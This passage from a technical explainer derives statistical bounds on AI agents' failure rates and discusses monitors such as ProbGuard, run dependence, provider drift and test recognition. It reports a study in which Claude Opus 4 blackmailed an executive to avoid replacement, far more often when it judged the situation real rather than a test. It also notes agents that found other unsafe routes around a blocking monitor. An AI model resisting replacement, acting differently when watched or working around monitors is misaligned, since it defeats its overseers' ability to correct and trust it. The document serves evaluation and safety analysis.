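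The amplification gets worse the longer an agent tends to stay in a state. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a state with two exits that have the same small probability. If each exit has probability 0.001 per step, and the learned chain assigns 0.0001 to one and 0.0019 to the other, each transition probability is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the computed chance of leaving by the first exit is 5 per cent instead of the true 50.

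Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the conditioning of a chain. For a given set of failure states, call a state undecided if failure from it is possible but not certain. Let ℓ be the smallest number of steps that gives every undecided state some chance of reaching a decided one, and let c be the lowest probability, over all undecided states, of doing so within ℓ steps. The ratio ℓ/c limits how far transition errors can grow. The conditioning number B is the largest such ratio over all the sets of states that the analyst might treat as failures. For the arguing customer, the probability of reaching a decided state in one step is 0.1, so B is 10.

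### How many visits each state needs

Wang and Sun call a learned chain M̂ (ε, δ)-PAC-correct for a safety property ψ if

Pr( |P_M̂(ψ) − P_M(ψ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here M is the true chain that governs the agent, P_M(ψ) is the probability that one of its runs satisfies ψ, and P_M̂(ψ) is the same probability computed from the learned chain. The outer probability is over the random traces used for learning. The statement has the same form as the PAC bound for a simple failure count, but the estimate comes from the learned chain.

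To reach this accuracy, they rely on a theorem by Bazille and colleagues that sets a minimum number of visits nᵢ for each state i:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [ 1/4 − ( |1/2 − p̂ᵢⱼ| − 2ε/3 )² ].

In this formula, p̂ᵢⱼ is the observed share of moves from i that go to j, and the analyst uses the successor j that requires the largest sample. If the square were zero, everything after the first factor would equal ln(2/δ′)/(2ε²), the sample size from Hoeffding's bound. The square reduces the required sample size when the observed share is far from one half, because outcomes then vary less. The estimates for all the states must be right at once, so the union bound is applied again by setting δ′ to δ divided by the number of states.

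The factor B² comes from error amplification. Keeping the error in the final result below ε requires transition probabilities accurate to about ε/B, and B times finer accuracy takes B² times as much data. The factor of 1.1 allows for the distortion from smoothing. Bazille and colleagues choose the amount they add to each count so that this distortion is at most a tenth of the statistical error. ProbGuard always adds 1, which distorts less than their choice after thousands of visits and more after a few.

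For the arguing customer, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 12,400 visits to the one uncertain state. A run visits it ten times on average, so this takes about 1,240 runs. Counting failed runs directly would give the failure probability to the same accuracy after about 103 runs. Wang and Sun print the formula with the successor whose share is furthest from one half, which would lower the requirement to about 6,300 visits, but their proof uses the larger requirement.

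### One question or every question

The additional runs give a broader guarantee, which covers every property in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for statements such as "the agent never pays before the customer confirms". The same bound applies even to properties the analyst thinks of after collecting the traces. Bazille and colleagues also prove that no learning method can give such a guarantee for all of linear temporal logic, a language that can describe more intricate patterns over time. However many traces the analyst has collected, there is some property in that language for which a tiny error in a single transition probability causes a large error in the result.

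If the analyst cares about only one failure, plain frequencies without smoothing are enough, and the number of traces needed does not depend on the conditioning number. Bazille and colleagues show that the failure probability computed from the plain-frequency chain, starting from the initial state, is exactly the share of traces that failed. In the traces, every arrival in a state is followed by a departure, so the flow of runs through the learned chain matches the flow in the data, and the same fraction ends in failure. For this question, the chain therefore needs no more traces than a direct count and gives the same estimate.

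How much more data the broader guarantee needs depends on how often runs reach the rarer states. Bazille and colleagues tried both approaches on five artificial systems with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. On a system with three states, they needed an average of 191 observed steps for a single failure property and 1,463 for all CTL properties. On a system of nine components that break and get repaired, the averages were 1,386 and 1,872,863. The nine components are almost never all broken at once, but the broader guarantee covers what happens next when they are, so the algorithm needs many observations of that state. A refund agent also has rare states, such as a large refund on a late order that the customer has not confirmed, and these may be the ones the shop most wants to know about.

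### What ProbGuard's experiments found

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on household tasks in a simulator, where GPT-4o-mini controlled the agent. They learned each chain from 30 traces. They calculated that the guarantee over all CTL properties, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for these tasks, whose conditioning numbers range from 1 to 481. The upper figure seems too low, because the formula above requires more than 12 million visits to every uncertain state when the conditioning number is 481. With 100,000 traces, each uncertain state would need over a hundred visits per trace on average.

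Wang and Sun give a range of 185 to 1,016 traces for the guarantee on a single failure property. Hoeffding's bound gives the lower figure at this accuracy, whatever the failure count. With 30 traces, the bound's margin is about 25 percentage points either way, wider than the gap between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. Wang and Sun acknowledge that 30 traces are too few for certification, and present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful in practice.

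| Monitor setting | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, the monitor prevents nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it also stops roughly four in five of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. A low unsafe rate alone doesn't show that a monitor is useful, because halting every task at the first step would reduce the rate to zero. With the "reflect" option, the agent completes about as many tasks as it does with stopping at θ = 0.3, at half the unsafe rate. These percentages count outcomes with the monitor running, so they are evidence about its usefulness on these tasks regardless of how accurate the chains were.

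A second set of experiments monitored Apollo, a self-driving platform that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At each step, a simulated car stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9 per cent and moves between states with probabilities below 1 in 100,000. The conditioning number is therefore between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Its square alone would put the required number of visits above 10¹⁴, so Wang and Sun estimate the driving model's transition probabilities from plain frequencies and give up the broader guarantee.

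In the reported experiments, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven driving scenarios that ended in one. False alarms make this result less impressive. On drives without a violation, the false alarm rate was zero at θ = 0.3, 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, came at θ = 0.7, where every safe drive also triggered an alarm. At θ = 0.3, which produced no false alarms, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, and in three of the seven scenarios the car had less than a second to react.

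Even an accurate chain describes the agent only as it behaved without the monitor. Once the monitor intervenes, the agent reads warnings that were absent from the traces and may act differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but a chain learned from unmonitored traces could not have predicted its result. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

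### If the agent is not a Markov chain

The PAC guarantee bounds the distance between the learned chain and the true one, so it assumes that a true chain exists over the chosen states. A language model normally picks its next action with the whole conversation in its context. Whether the agent behaves like a Markov chain therefore depends on whether the predicates keep everything from the conversation that affects that action.

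Suppose every request in the sample is late. The agent first looks up the delivery date in half of the runs and skips this step in the other half. It then asks what is wrong with the item, and the customer answers. The agent refuses in every run where it looked up the date and pays in every run where it did not. The analyst has defined a state for each step: "looked up", "skipped", "asked", "answered", "refused" and "paid". Half of the moves out of "answered" lead to "refused" and half to "paid".

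The learned chain gives a 50 per cent probability of failure after both "skipped" and "looked up", because every run passes through "asked" and "answered", and neither state records whether the agent looked up the date. The real probability is 100 per cent after "skipped" and zero after "looked up". A monitor with θ = 0.7 would interrupt every run, and one with θ = 0.3 would interrupt none. More traces only bring the estimate closer to 50 per cent. The error appears only in the middle of a run, where the monitor uses the model. At the start of a run, the chain's failure probability is right because it equals the share of failed traces, whether or not the agent is Markov.

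Splitting "asked" and "answered" according to whether the agent looked up the date would repair the chain. But ProbGuard takes its predicates from the safety rule, and a rule about late refunds might not cover whether the agent looked anything up. Adding predicates can also require more traces, because each one can double the number of states, and the guarantee requires enough visits to every state that occurs. Twenty predicates allow over a million states. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of predicates.

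Bazille and colleagues prove the guarantee for a single failure property only for runs that start in the initial state, but ProbGuard compares its threshold with the failure probability from the agent's current state. If one run in fifty reaches a given state, about 20 of 1,000 traces pass through it, which is only enough to estimate the failure probability from that state to within about 30 percentage points. ProbGuard also samples tasks uniformly by default, so the learned probabilities may not apply to the mix of requests that the shop's customers send.

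ProbGuard's stopping rule raises another problem. The algorithm adds one trace at a time and stops as soon as every state has enough visits. The required number of visits depends on the data, because both B and the observed shares do, so an unrepresentative series of traces could distort the estimate and end the sampling at the same moment. This is the early-stopping problem from the previous section. Wang and Sun's proof does not account for it, because it applies the theorem at the stopping point as if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

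The practical effect may be small, because the bound is loose. Bazille and colleagues ran their own stopping algorithm 1,000 times on each of two three-state systems. The error stayed within ε in 999 runs on one system and 995 on the other, when 950 would have been enough. However, both systems were in fact Markov chains. To avoid the problem, an analyst can use a small pilot sample to choose the number of traces and then collect that many fresh ones, or use one of the bounds for repeated checks described later.

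### Testing whether a chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a procedure from April 2026 that checks whether a chain fits the traces before anyone uses it. The paper's opening example is a refund agent, much like the shop's, with a success rate of 72 per cent on τ-bench. Its developers want to know how it would do with a higher step limit.

TraceToChain finds the states automatically. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code, and then groups similar steps into clusters. The model is an absorbing chain, in which every run eventually ends in one of two final states, success or failure, and stays there. From it, the analyst can calculate R(d), the probability of success within d steps:

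R(d) = s·(I − Qᵈ)·(I − Q)⁻¹·r.

The matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between non-final states, r holds the probability of immediate success from each of them, s marks the starting state, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends. For the customer who keeps arguing, where success is a correct refusal, the formula reduces to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ). The agent succeeds within 10 steps in 59 per cent of runs, within 20 in 79 per cent, and eventually in 90 per cent. The shop could use these probabilities to decide how many steps to allow. But for limits beyond the length of its recorded runs, the result depends entirely on the model being right.

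The chain is acceptable if it passes two tests. The first compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. A second-order chain always fits the traces at least as well, so the comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each additional parameter. The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps in successful runs. If either test fails, the analyst is supposed to redefine the states or split the data rather than use the chain.

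For chains that pass, the procedure computes 95 per cent intervals both from a Bayesian posterior and by resampling whole traces. In one example, the estimated chance that a tool call leads directly to success is 6.4 per cent, with an interval from 3.9 to 9.4. For a retry, which is a rarer step, the estimate is 3.4 per cent, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.2. These intervals cover the uncertainty from having few traces, assuming the chain is the right kind of model.

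*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also proposes a simple check for differences between runs that the chain leaves out. If all runs were independent draws from one chain with success probability R, then k runs would all succeed with probability Rᵏ. If all k succeed much more often than this, as GPT-4o's runs did on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the runs share something the chain leaves out, such as the difficulty of the task.

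In simulations, the procedure accepted the chain in all 30 sets of traces that came from a first-order chain. For 15 sets from a second-order chain, the comparison of the two models rejected all 15, but the test of step counts, which checks only how long runs take, rejected none.

Both tests can still miss a longer memory. In the skipped-lookup example, the decisive step comes three moves before the outcome. Knowing the last two states does not help predict what follows "answered", because the state before it is always "asked", so the comparison favours the simpler chain. All successful runs have the same length, so the step counts match as well. The procedure would therefore accept a chain that puts the probability of failure at 50 per cent after a step that always leads to failure.

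The main validation used seven simulated systems modelled on well-known agent frameworks. For each one, a known absorbing chain generated 400 noisy traces. TraceToChain learned from half of them and predicted the success curve of the other half. The largest error on any curve was 0.053, which is about what chance would produce with 200 test traces. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when the traces come from one, but not whether traces of real agents are close enough to a Markov chain. The paper leaves tests on raw traces from τ-bench and from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, for later work, because they first need a stable way of describing each step.

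### Updating the model during deployment

ProbGuard and TraceToChain both learn from a fixed collection of traces. Koohestani (2025) proposes *AgentGuard*, which keeps learning while the agent works. AgentGuard records each action and its outcome, updates the estimated transition probabilities from observed frequencies, and periodically runs a model checker on the current model. If the checker's result crosses a limit set by the user, AgentGuard can send an alert or trigger an automatic response. The software is a proof of concept, and developers have to define the states by hand.

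AgentGuard models the agent as a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the random result of that action. Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code in 75 per cent of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25 per cent. AgentGuard can compute the maximum probability of a successful fix, which Koohestani suggests as a prediction of whether the agent will succeed. But this is the probability of success if the agent always makes the best choice. If searching the code led to a fix 40 per cent of the time and looking for similar calls 80 per cent, the maximum would be 80 per cent, but the agent would succeed in only 50 per cent of its attempts because it usually searches the code. The maximum probability of a failure is a cautious estimate, because it is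 calculated for an agent that always makes the worst choice.

The model checker's results are correct for the model at the time of the check. Koohestani gives no sample-size requirement or interval around the results, so a probability of 60 per cent looks the same on the dashboard whether it is based on five observed transitions or 5,000. There is also no bound on the difference between the model and the agent, and updating the model frequently does not provide one when the agent changes.

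If the estimates are frequencies over all past transitions, old data can hide a recent change. Suppose a state has led to a wrongful refund in 2 per cent of 1,000 visits, and a model update then raises the true rate to 20 per cent. After 100 further visits, the estimate has risen only to about 3.6 per cent. The shop could discard older transitions to make the estimate react faster, but it would then have fewer visits to each state and a wider margin of error.

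## Where independence and stationarity fail for agents

The bounds on failure counts and on learned Markov chains both require independent runs from one fixed distribution. In a May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not meet this requirement, so standard PAC theory is "not directly applicable" to them. If that were true of every agent, the shop could conclude nothing from its 3,000 runs.

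### The case against PAC bounds

The argument has two parts. The first is that a language model samples its tokens, so identical instructions may yield a different plan each time, which Bensalem and colleagues describe as non-stationarity. The second is that each step of a trace depends on the steps before it, whereas PAC bounds require independence. (They also name two obstacles to combining bounds from several layers of safety checks, which a later section covers.)

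The first part treats random behaviour as changing behaviour, but the coin tosses showed that they differ. If the shop fixes the model, prompt, tools and sampling settings, and every run starts afresh with a new request from the same population, the runs are i.i.d., however much their plans vary.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how much such runs can differ. They ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens of the agent's reasoning were identical. The wording differed slightly at the 94th token, and the first search was slightly different too. In one run the agent searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. The runs used temperature 0, at which a model should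 always pick the most probable token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences.

The overall success rate varied much less. In one set of ten rounds at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B solved 22.3 per cent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between rounds. If its chance of success on each task had not changed between rounds, random variation alone could have produced a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. The results therefore show no sign of a change, although ten rounds are too few to rule out a small one.

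The second part of the argument is true of steps but not of runs. A PAC bound requires the values Z₁, …, Zₙ to be independent of one another. Each run adds only one value, so dependence between steps within a run does not by itself make these values dependent.

The objection does hold if an analyst counts steps as trials. Suppose an agent either misreads the policy at the start of a run and breaks it at every step, or reads it correctly and never breaks it. Thirty clean runs of ten steps each contain 300 clean steps, so the zero-failure rule would put the failure rate per step below 1 per cent. But the steps of a run succeed or fail together, so there are only 30 independent observations, and the valid upper limit is 9.5 per cent.

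This mistake would be easy to make in the architecture that Bensalem and colleagues propose, because one of its layers checks a robot's movements continuously. A bound that counted every check as a trial would be far too tight. PAC theory applies directly to the share of runs in which every check passed, because that share is an average of independent values.

Token sampling therefore does not invalidate the shop's bound. The bound fails when the runs depend on one another, or when the test runs come from a different distribution than the runs the bound is meant to describe.

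### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Repeating a task gives some information about new tasks, even though it does not add a new draw from the population of tasks. The shop can calculate how much information a repeat gives.

Suppose the shop draws n tasks at random and runs each one m times. Let σ² = p(1 − p) be the variance of one result on a randomly drawn task. Two runs of the same task tend to agree, since both are more likely to fail if the task is hard. Their covariance equals the variance of the failure rate across tasks. Dividing this covariance by σ² gives the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if every task either always fails or always succeeds.

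The sum of the m results on one task has a variance made up of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average, and dividing by n gives the variance of the overall failure rate:

Var(p̂) = σ²/(nm) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With nm independent runs, the variance would be σ²/(nm). Correlation between runs of the same task multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known in survey sampling as the design effect, so the data are equivalent to nm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent runs. With 50 tasks, 20 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. More repeats of the same 50 tasks could not raise this number above 100.

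The observed failure rate is still right on average, but an interval that ignores the design effect is too narrow by a factor of about 3.2. The shop can't put n = 95 into Hoeffding's formula, because 95 describes the variance of the estimate and the formula needs a count of independent values. For a guaranteed interval, it can treat each of the 50 task averages as one independent value between 0 and 1. At 95 per cent confidence this gives a half-width of 0.19, compared with 0.043 for 1,000 different tasks.

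If the claim concerns only those 50 tasks, the sample size is the full 1,000 runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence but not identical distributions, so the average failure rate on the 50 tasks lies within 0.043 of the observed rate with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is tight enough to check, for example, whether a new prompt has made the agent much worse on this suite.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ by running each question 64 times. On GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require information from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. At these values, 64 runs of one question provide as much information as 1.3 to 3.2 runs of different questions.

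One formula for the standard error in the same work ignores ρ and divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, this would give a margin of 1.5 percentage points around an accuracy of 77 per cent. Mustahsan and colleagues report a margin of 8.5 points, which is what the variation between the 50 questions implies.

For a fixed budget, they advise using as many tasks as possible and repeating each one less often. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. For benchmarks that must repeat tasks, *PhysDesignBench* (2026) resamples whole tasks and then resamples the runs within each one.

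New tasks take work to write, so evaluations often get many runs from a small number of tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) states that its 1,080 episodes are not 1,080 independent problems, because they reuse 24 base tasks.

Running a task repeatedly is still the only way to learn how reliably an agent solves it. On the 34 hardest tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent solved 11 at least once in three runs, but only one in all three. A single success on one of the other ten was therefore weak evidence that the agent would solve it again.

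### State that carries over between runs

Runs also become dependent when one leaves something behind for the next, such as a note in the agent's memory, a file or a changed database. Suppose the shop clears the refund agent's notes every Monday, and the agent handles 300 requests a week. In one week out of ten, it writes an early note that a hospital stay is an exception to the 30-day limit, and it then wrongly pays refunds on 20 per cent of that week's requests. It makes no mistakes in other weeks, so its long-run failure rate is 2 per cent. If the shop tests the agent for a single week, it has a 90 per cent chance of seeing 300 clean runs and concluding, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, which is false. The weeks are independent but the runs within a week are not, so the shop has only one independent observation.

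A reset between runs removes this dependence if it restores everything that could affect the next run. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents, lists restoring a snapshot of the file system, clearing temporary directories and restarting services as ways to do this.

Even a thorough reset can fail if an earlier run still has an operation pending. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, demonstrated this by replaying fixed tool calls in pairs of runs. The first run scheduled a write to a service, and the second then used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the write arrived late and changed the second run's score. The write never changed the score when the service stored the two runs' data separately, or when the evaluator waited for the write to finish before resetting and checking the service. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves,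 so these results don't measure how common the problem is. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute report of a real case in which an agent left behind instructions and files that later test runs found and used.

Late effects can also make the failure indicator wrong. When Casheekar and Tangirala scored each run as soon as it ended, they missed all 150 of the delayed writes that later succeeded. Similarly, a wrongful refund still pending when the refund agent's run ends could be recorded as Z = 0, even though the customer receives the money an hour later.

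Many deployed agents keep their memory on purpose. Resetting such an agent before every test run makes the runs independent, but the bound then describes an agent with an empty memory. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) compared three models on the same tasks with and without resets. Each session without resets contained up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 software repairs. Without resets, the average success rate of DeepSeek v4 Pro fell by 5.9 percentage points, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 and 0.3 points of their results with resets.

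All three models nevertheless worked differently, producing 20 to 60 per cent less output. On the assistant tasks, this began with the second task of a session. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts but stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks, so one mistake could affect many tasks. Across 1,574 runs, the success rate was 77.2 per cent with scripts that had a fixed limit of this kind and 86.7 per cent with scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

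The average success rate can hide such effects. On the software repairs, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 0.2 points without resets, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. The amount of history retained also matters. When sessions kept up to 900,000 tokens of history, all three models did worse on the repairs than with resets, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1 points.

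A bound from runs with resets can therefore be too low or too high for an agent that keeps its memory, depending on the model and the length of the session. To get a valid bound, the shop can test whole sessions of realistic length and count each session as one trial. Froger and colleagues similarly compute their intervals by resampling entire sessions. Their 420 repair tasks form only 11 sequences, so this approach needs much more data than you would expect from the number of tasks.

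### Agents that modify themselves

Some agents also rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. Under the definition used so far, each edit creates a new agent with its own failure probability, so earlier runs bound only the failure rates of earlier versions. If the agent keeps the edits that do best on a visible set of tests, its results on those tests will also understate its true failure rate, just as they do for a developer who keeps the best of twenty prompts. The developer can count the prompts and correct for them, but nobody may know how many versions a self-modifying agent could have produced.

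Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study the corresponding problem for a system that learns a predictor from i.i.d. examples and can change how it learns. They prove that PAC learning remains possible if and only if the set of all predictors the system could reach has bounded capacity, a measure of how many different patterns the set can fit. In their example, a learner fits polynomials and raises the degree whenever this improves its own measure of success. Capping the degree preserves the guarantee, but without a cap, each step can look like an improvement while the capacity of the set grows too large for the amount of data. They propose accepting a change to the learner only if it improves results on separate validation data by a fixed margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

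The theorem does not give a failure bound for the refund agent. The same labelled example can test every candidate predictor, but a run shows only how one version of the agent behaves. Even if the agent could choose among only ten versions of itself, the shop would have to run all ten. In practice, the shop has to freeze the version it tests and test again before releasing an edited one.

### Silent changes by the provider

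The shop's agent may change even if the shop doesn't modify it. Most agents call a model on another company's servers, and that company can change the model or the software that runs it without notice.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often this happens. For more than four months, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) across ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints.

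Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these numbers fluctuate a little even when the model is unchanged, Chauvin and colleagues averaged each token's log probability over 24 hourly samples, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They flagged a change if this difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means the probability changed by a factor of about 2.7.

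The rule is so strict that random fluctuation is unlikely to explain many of the 37 cases, and some smaller changes probably went unnoticed. But the study had no independent record of real changes to check the results against. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the flagged cases was probably a superficial change in how the provider decoded tokens. It also works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints returned them.

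The 37 cases amount to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed at this rate, test runs collected over three months would have about a one in five chance of spanning a change. However, the rate differed between providers, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, detects model changes from output tokens alone. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter which is more likely. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog, which stated that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had been redirected to a different one with 14 billion. Requesting a model by its exact version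 name therefore does not guarantee that the provider will serve it.

These findings do not show that the changed models failed more often, and the evidence on that point is mixed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a hint that the model had silently changed. With only three to five runs per prompt, randomness could explain the result just as well, and they acknowledge that users cannot tell the two apart without information from the provider. They also cite GPT-4 as a case of drift without a version change, because the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent within three months in 2023. But Chauvin and colleagues point out in their log-probability study that this comparison used explicitly different versions.

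In a better-documented case, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that faults in its own infrastructure had degraded Claude's responses. Chauvin and colleagues write that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A bound from earlier runs is too low if a change makes the agent worse and too high if a change makes it better. The shop can avoid most such changes by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. If it uses a hosted model, it can pin the version, watch for changes with the detectors described later, and collect fresh runs when it detects a change.

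### Tasks and customers that differ from the test

The shop's test runs may be i.i.d. and still come from the wrong distribution. The bound can then be too low or too high. It was too high for the test suite in which half the requests came from pleading customers. If only the proportions are wrong, the shop can estimate a failure rate for each kind of request, then average the rates, weighting each by how often customers send that kind of request.

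This does not work for kinds of request that the test left out. If these make up a share η of future requests, and the agent fails on a share p of the rest, its overall failure rate can be as high as (1 − η)p + η. With p at most 5 per cent and η = 0.05, that limit is almost 10 per cent. More test runs can reduce the first term but not the second.

The test conditions also have to match those in deployment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A shop that tested its agent on a powerful server and deployed it on a small one could therefore underestimate the agent's failure rate.

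Customers can also change their requests in response to what the agent does. If one of them posts online that mentioning a hospital stay gets a late refund approved, more customers will mention one. The agent will then fail more often, and an upper bound on its failure rate computed from last month's requests will be too low, even if the shop sampled them at random. Sampling this month's requests helps until customers find another claim that works.

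### Models that recognise a test

A model may also act differently because it has noticed signs of a test. In a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked as a company's email agent and could blackmail an executive to prevent its replacement. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. The experimenters did not assign runs to these two groups, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The model's statements may also not match what influenced its behaviour.

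If models behave better when they recognise a test, a bound from test runs is too low for deployment. Suppose a share r of the shop's test runs contains nothing that the model recognises as a test, and that the agent behaves in those runs as it would with real customers. Let q be its failure rate in those runs. The failure rate over the whole test is then at least r·q, so

q ≤ p/r.

After 300 clean runs, the shop can put p, the failure rate in the test, below 1 per cent. If the model failed to recognise only one run in ten as a test, the limit for real customers is 10 per cent, and if it recognised every run, the test gives no limit. The shop does not know r, the share of runs that went unrecognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The shop can try to increase r by replaying real requests on a copy of its systems, with payments blocked. But it can't prove that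 the model did not recognise the test, and more runs of the same test would not help.

| Violation | Assumption broken | What fixes it by design | What no design fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps counted as trials | Independence | Count whole runs | Nothing remains if the runs are independent |
| Repeated runs of the same tasks, for a claim about new tasks | Independence | Sample fresh tasks, or count each task once | A shortage of distinct tasks |
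| Memory, files or services that carry over | Independence, often also stationarity | Reset and check everything before each run, or count whole sessions | Effects on outside systems that the tester cannot restore |
| Self-modification | Stationarity | Freeze the version, and test each new one | The failure rate of versions that do not exist yet |
| Silent changes by the provider | Stationarity | Pin the version, or run the model on own hardware | Changes that the provider makes under the same version name |
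| Different tasks, users or conditions | Same distribution in test and deployment | Sample recent real requests, and test under real conditions | New kinds of request, and customers who adapt to the agent |
| Test recognition | Same distribution in test and deployment | Make test runs as similar as possible to real ones | Uncertainty about what the model has noticed |

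## Bounds that allow dependent runs and changing failure rates

A bound can hold even when runs depend on one another and the failure rate changes, if it applies to the average chance of failure across the observed runs rather than to one fixed failure rate.

### Subtracting the conditional failure probability

Let pₜ again be the conditional failure probability of run t, the chance that it fails given everything that happened in earlier runs. It can change from run to run and depend on the agent's notes or on what customers have learned. Whatever happened in earlier runs, the failure indicator Zₜ has conditional expected value pₜ, so the difference Zₜ − pₜ has conditional expected value zero. If pₜ is 0.2, for example, the difference is 0.8 with probability 0.2 and −0.2 with probability 0.8, which averages to zero.

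The running total of these differences is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

Hoeffding's proof used independence only to split the mean of an exponential into n factors, one per run. With a martingale, the factors can come out one at a time, starting with the last run. Given any history, the difference for that run has mean zero and two possible values that lie 1 apart, so its factor obeys the same limit as before. The same step then works for the run before it, and so on back to the first. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which for failure indicators reads

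Pr( |p̂ − p̄ₙ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²), where p̄ₙ = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.

The shop still needs 738 runs for ε = 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. Textbooks often give a weaker version of this bound. *A gentle introduction to the differential equation method and dynamic concentration* (2020), for example, assumes only that no step changes the total by more than a constant C. With C = 1, the shop would need four times as many runs, because that version allows each difference to range from −1 to 1.

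The bound has the same width as Hoeffding's, but it applies to p̄ₙ, the average conditional failure probability over the past runs. If the agent that wrote a mistaken note about hospital stays in one week out of ten has a week of 300 clean runs, the shop can conclude that this average was below 1 per cent in that week, but not that the long-run failure rate is below 1 per cent.

The inequality still requires a correct failure indicator for every run, and the shop has to fix n in advance. It also applies only to the tasks and conditions of the observed runs.

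### The zero-failure rule without independence

The rule that 300 clean runs put the failure rate below 1 per cent also survives without independence. The proof uses a different martingale:

Mₙ = (1 if none of the first n runs failed, otherwise 0) / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)].

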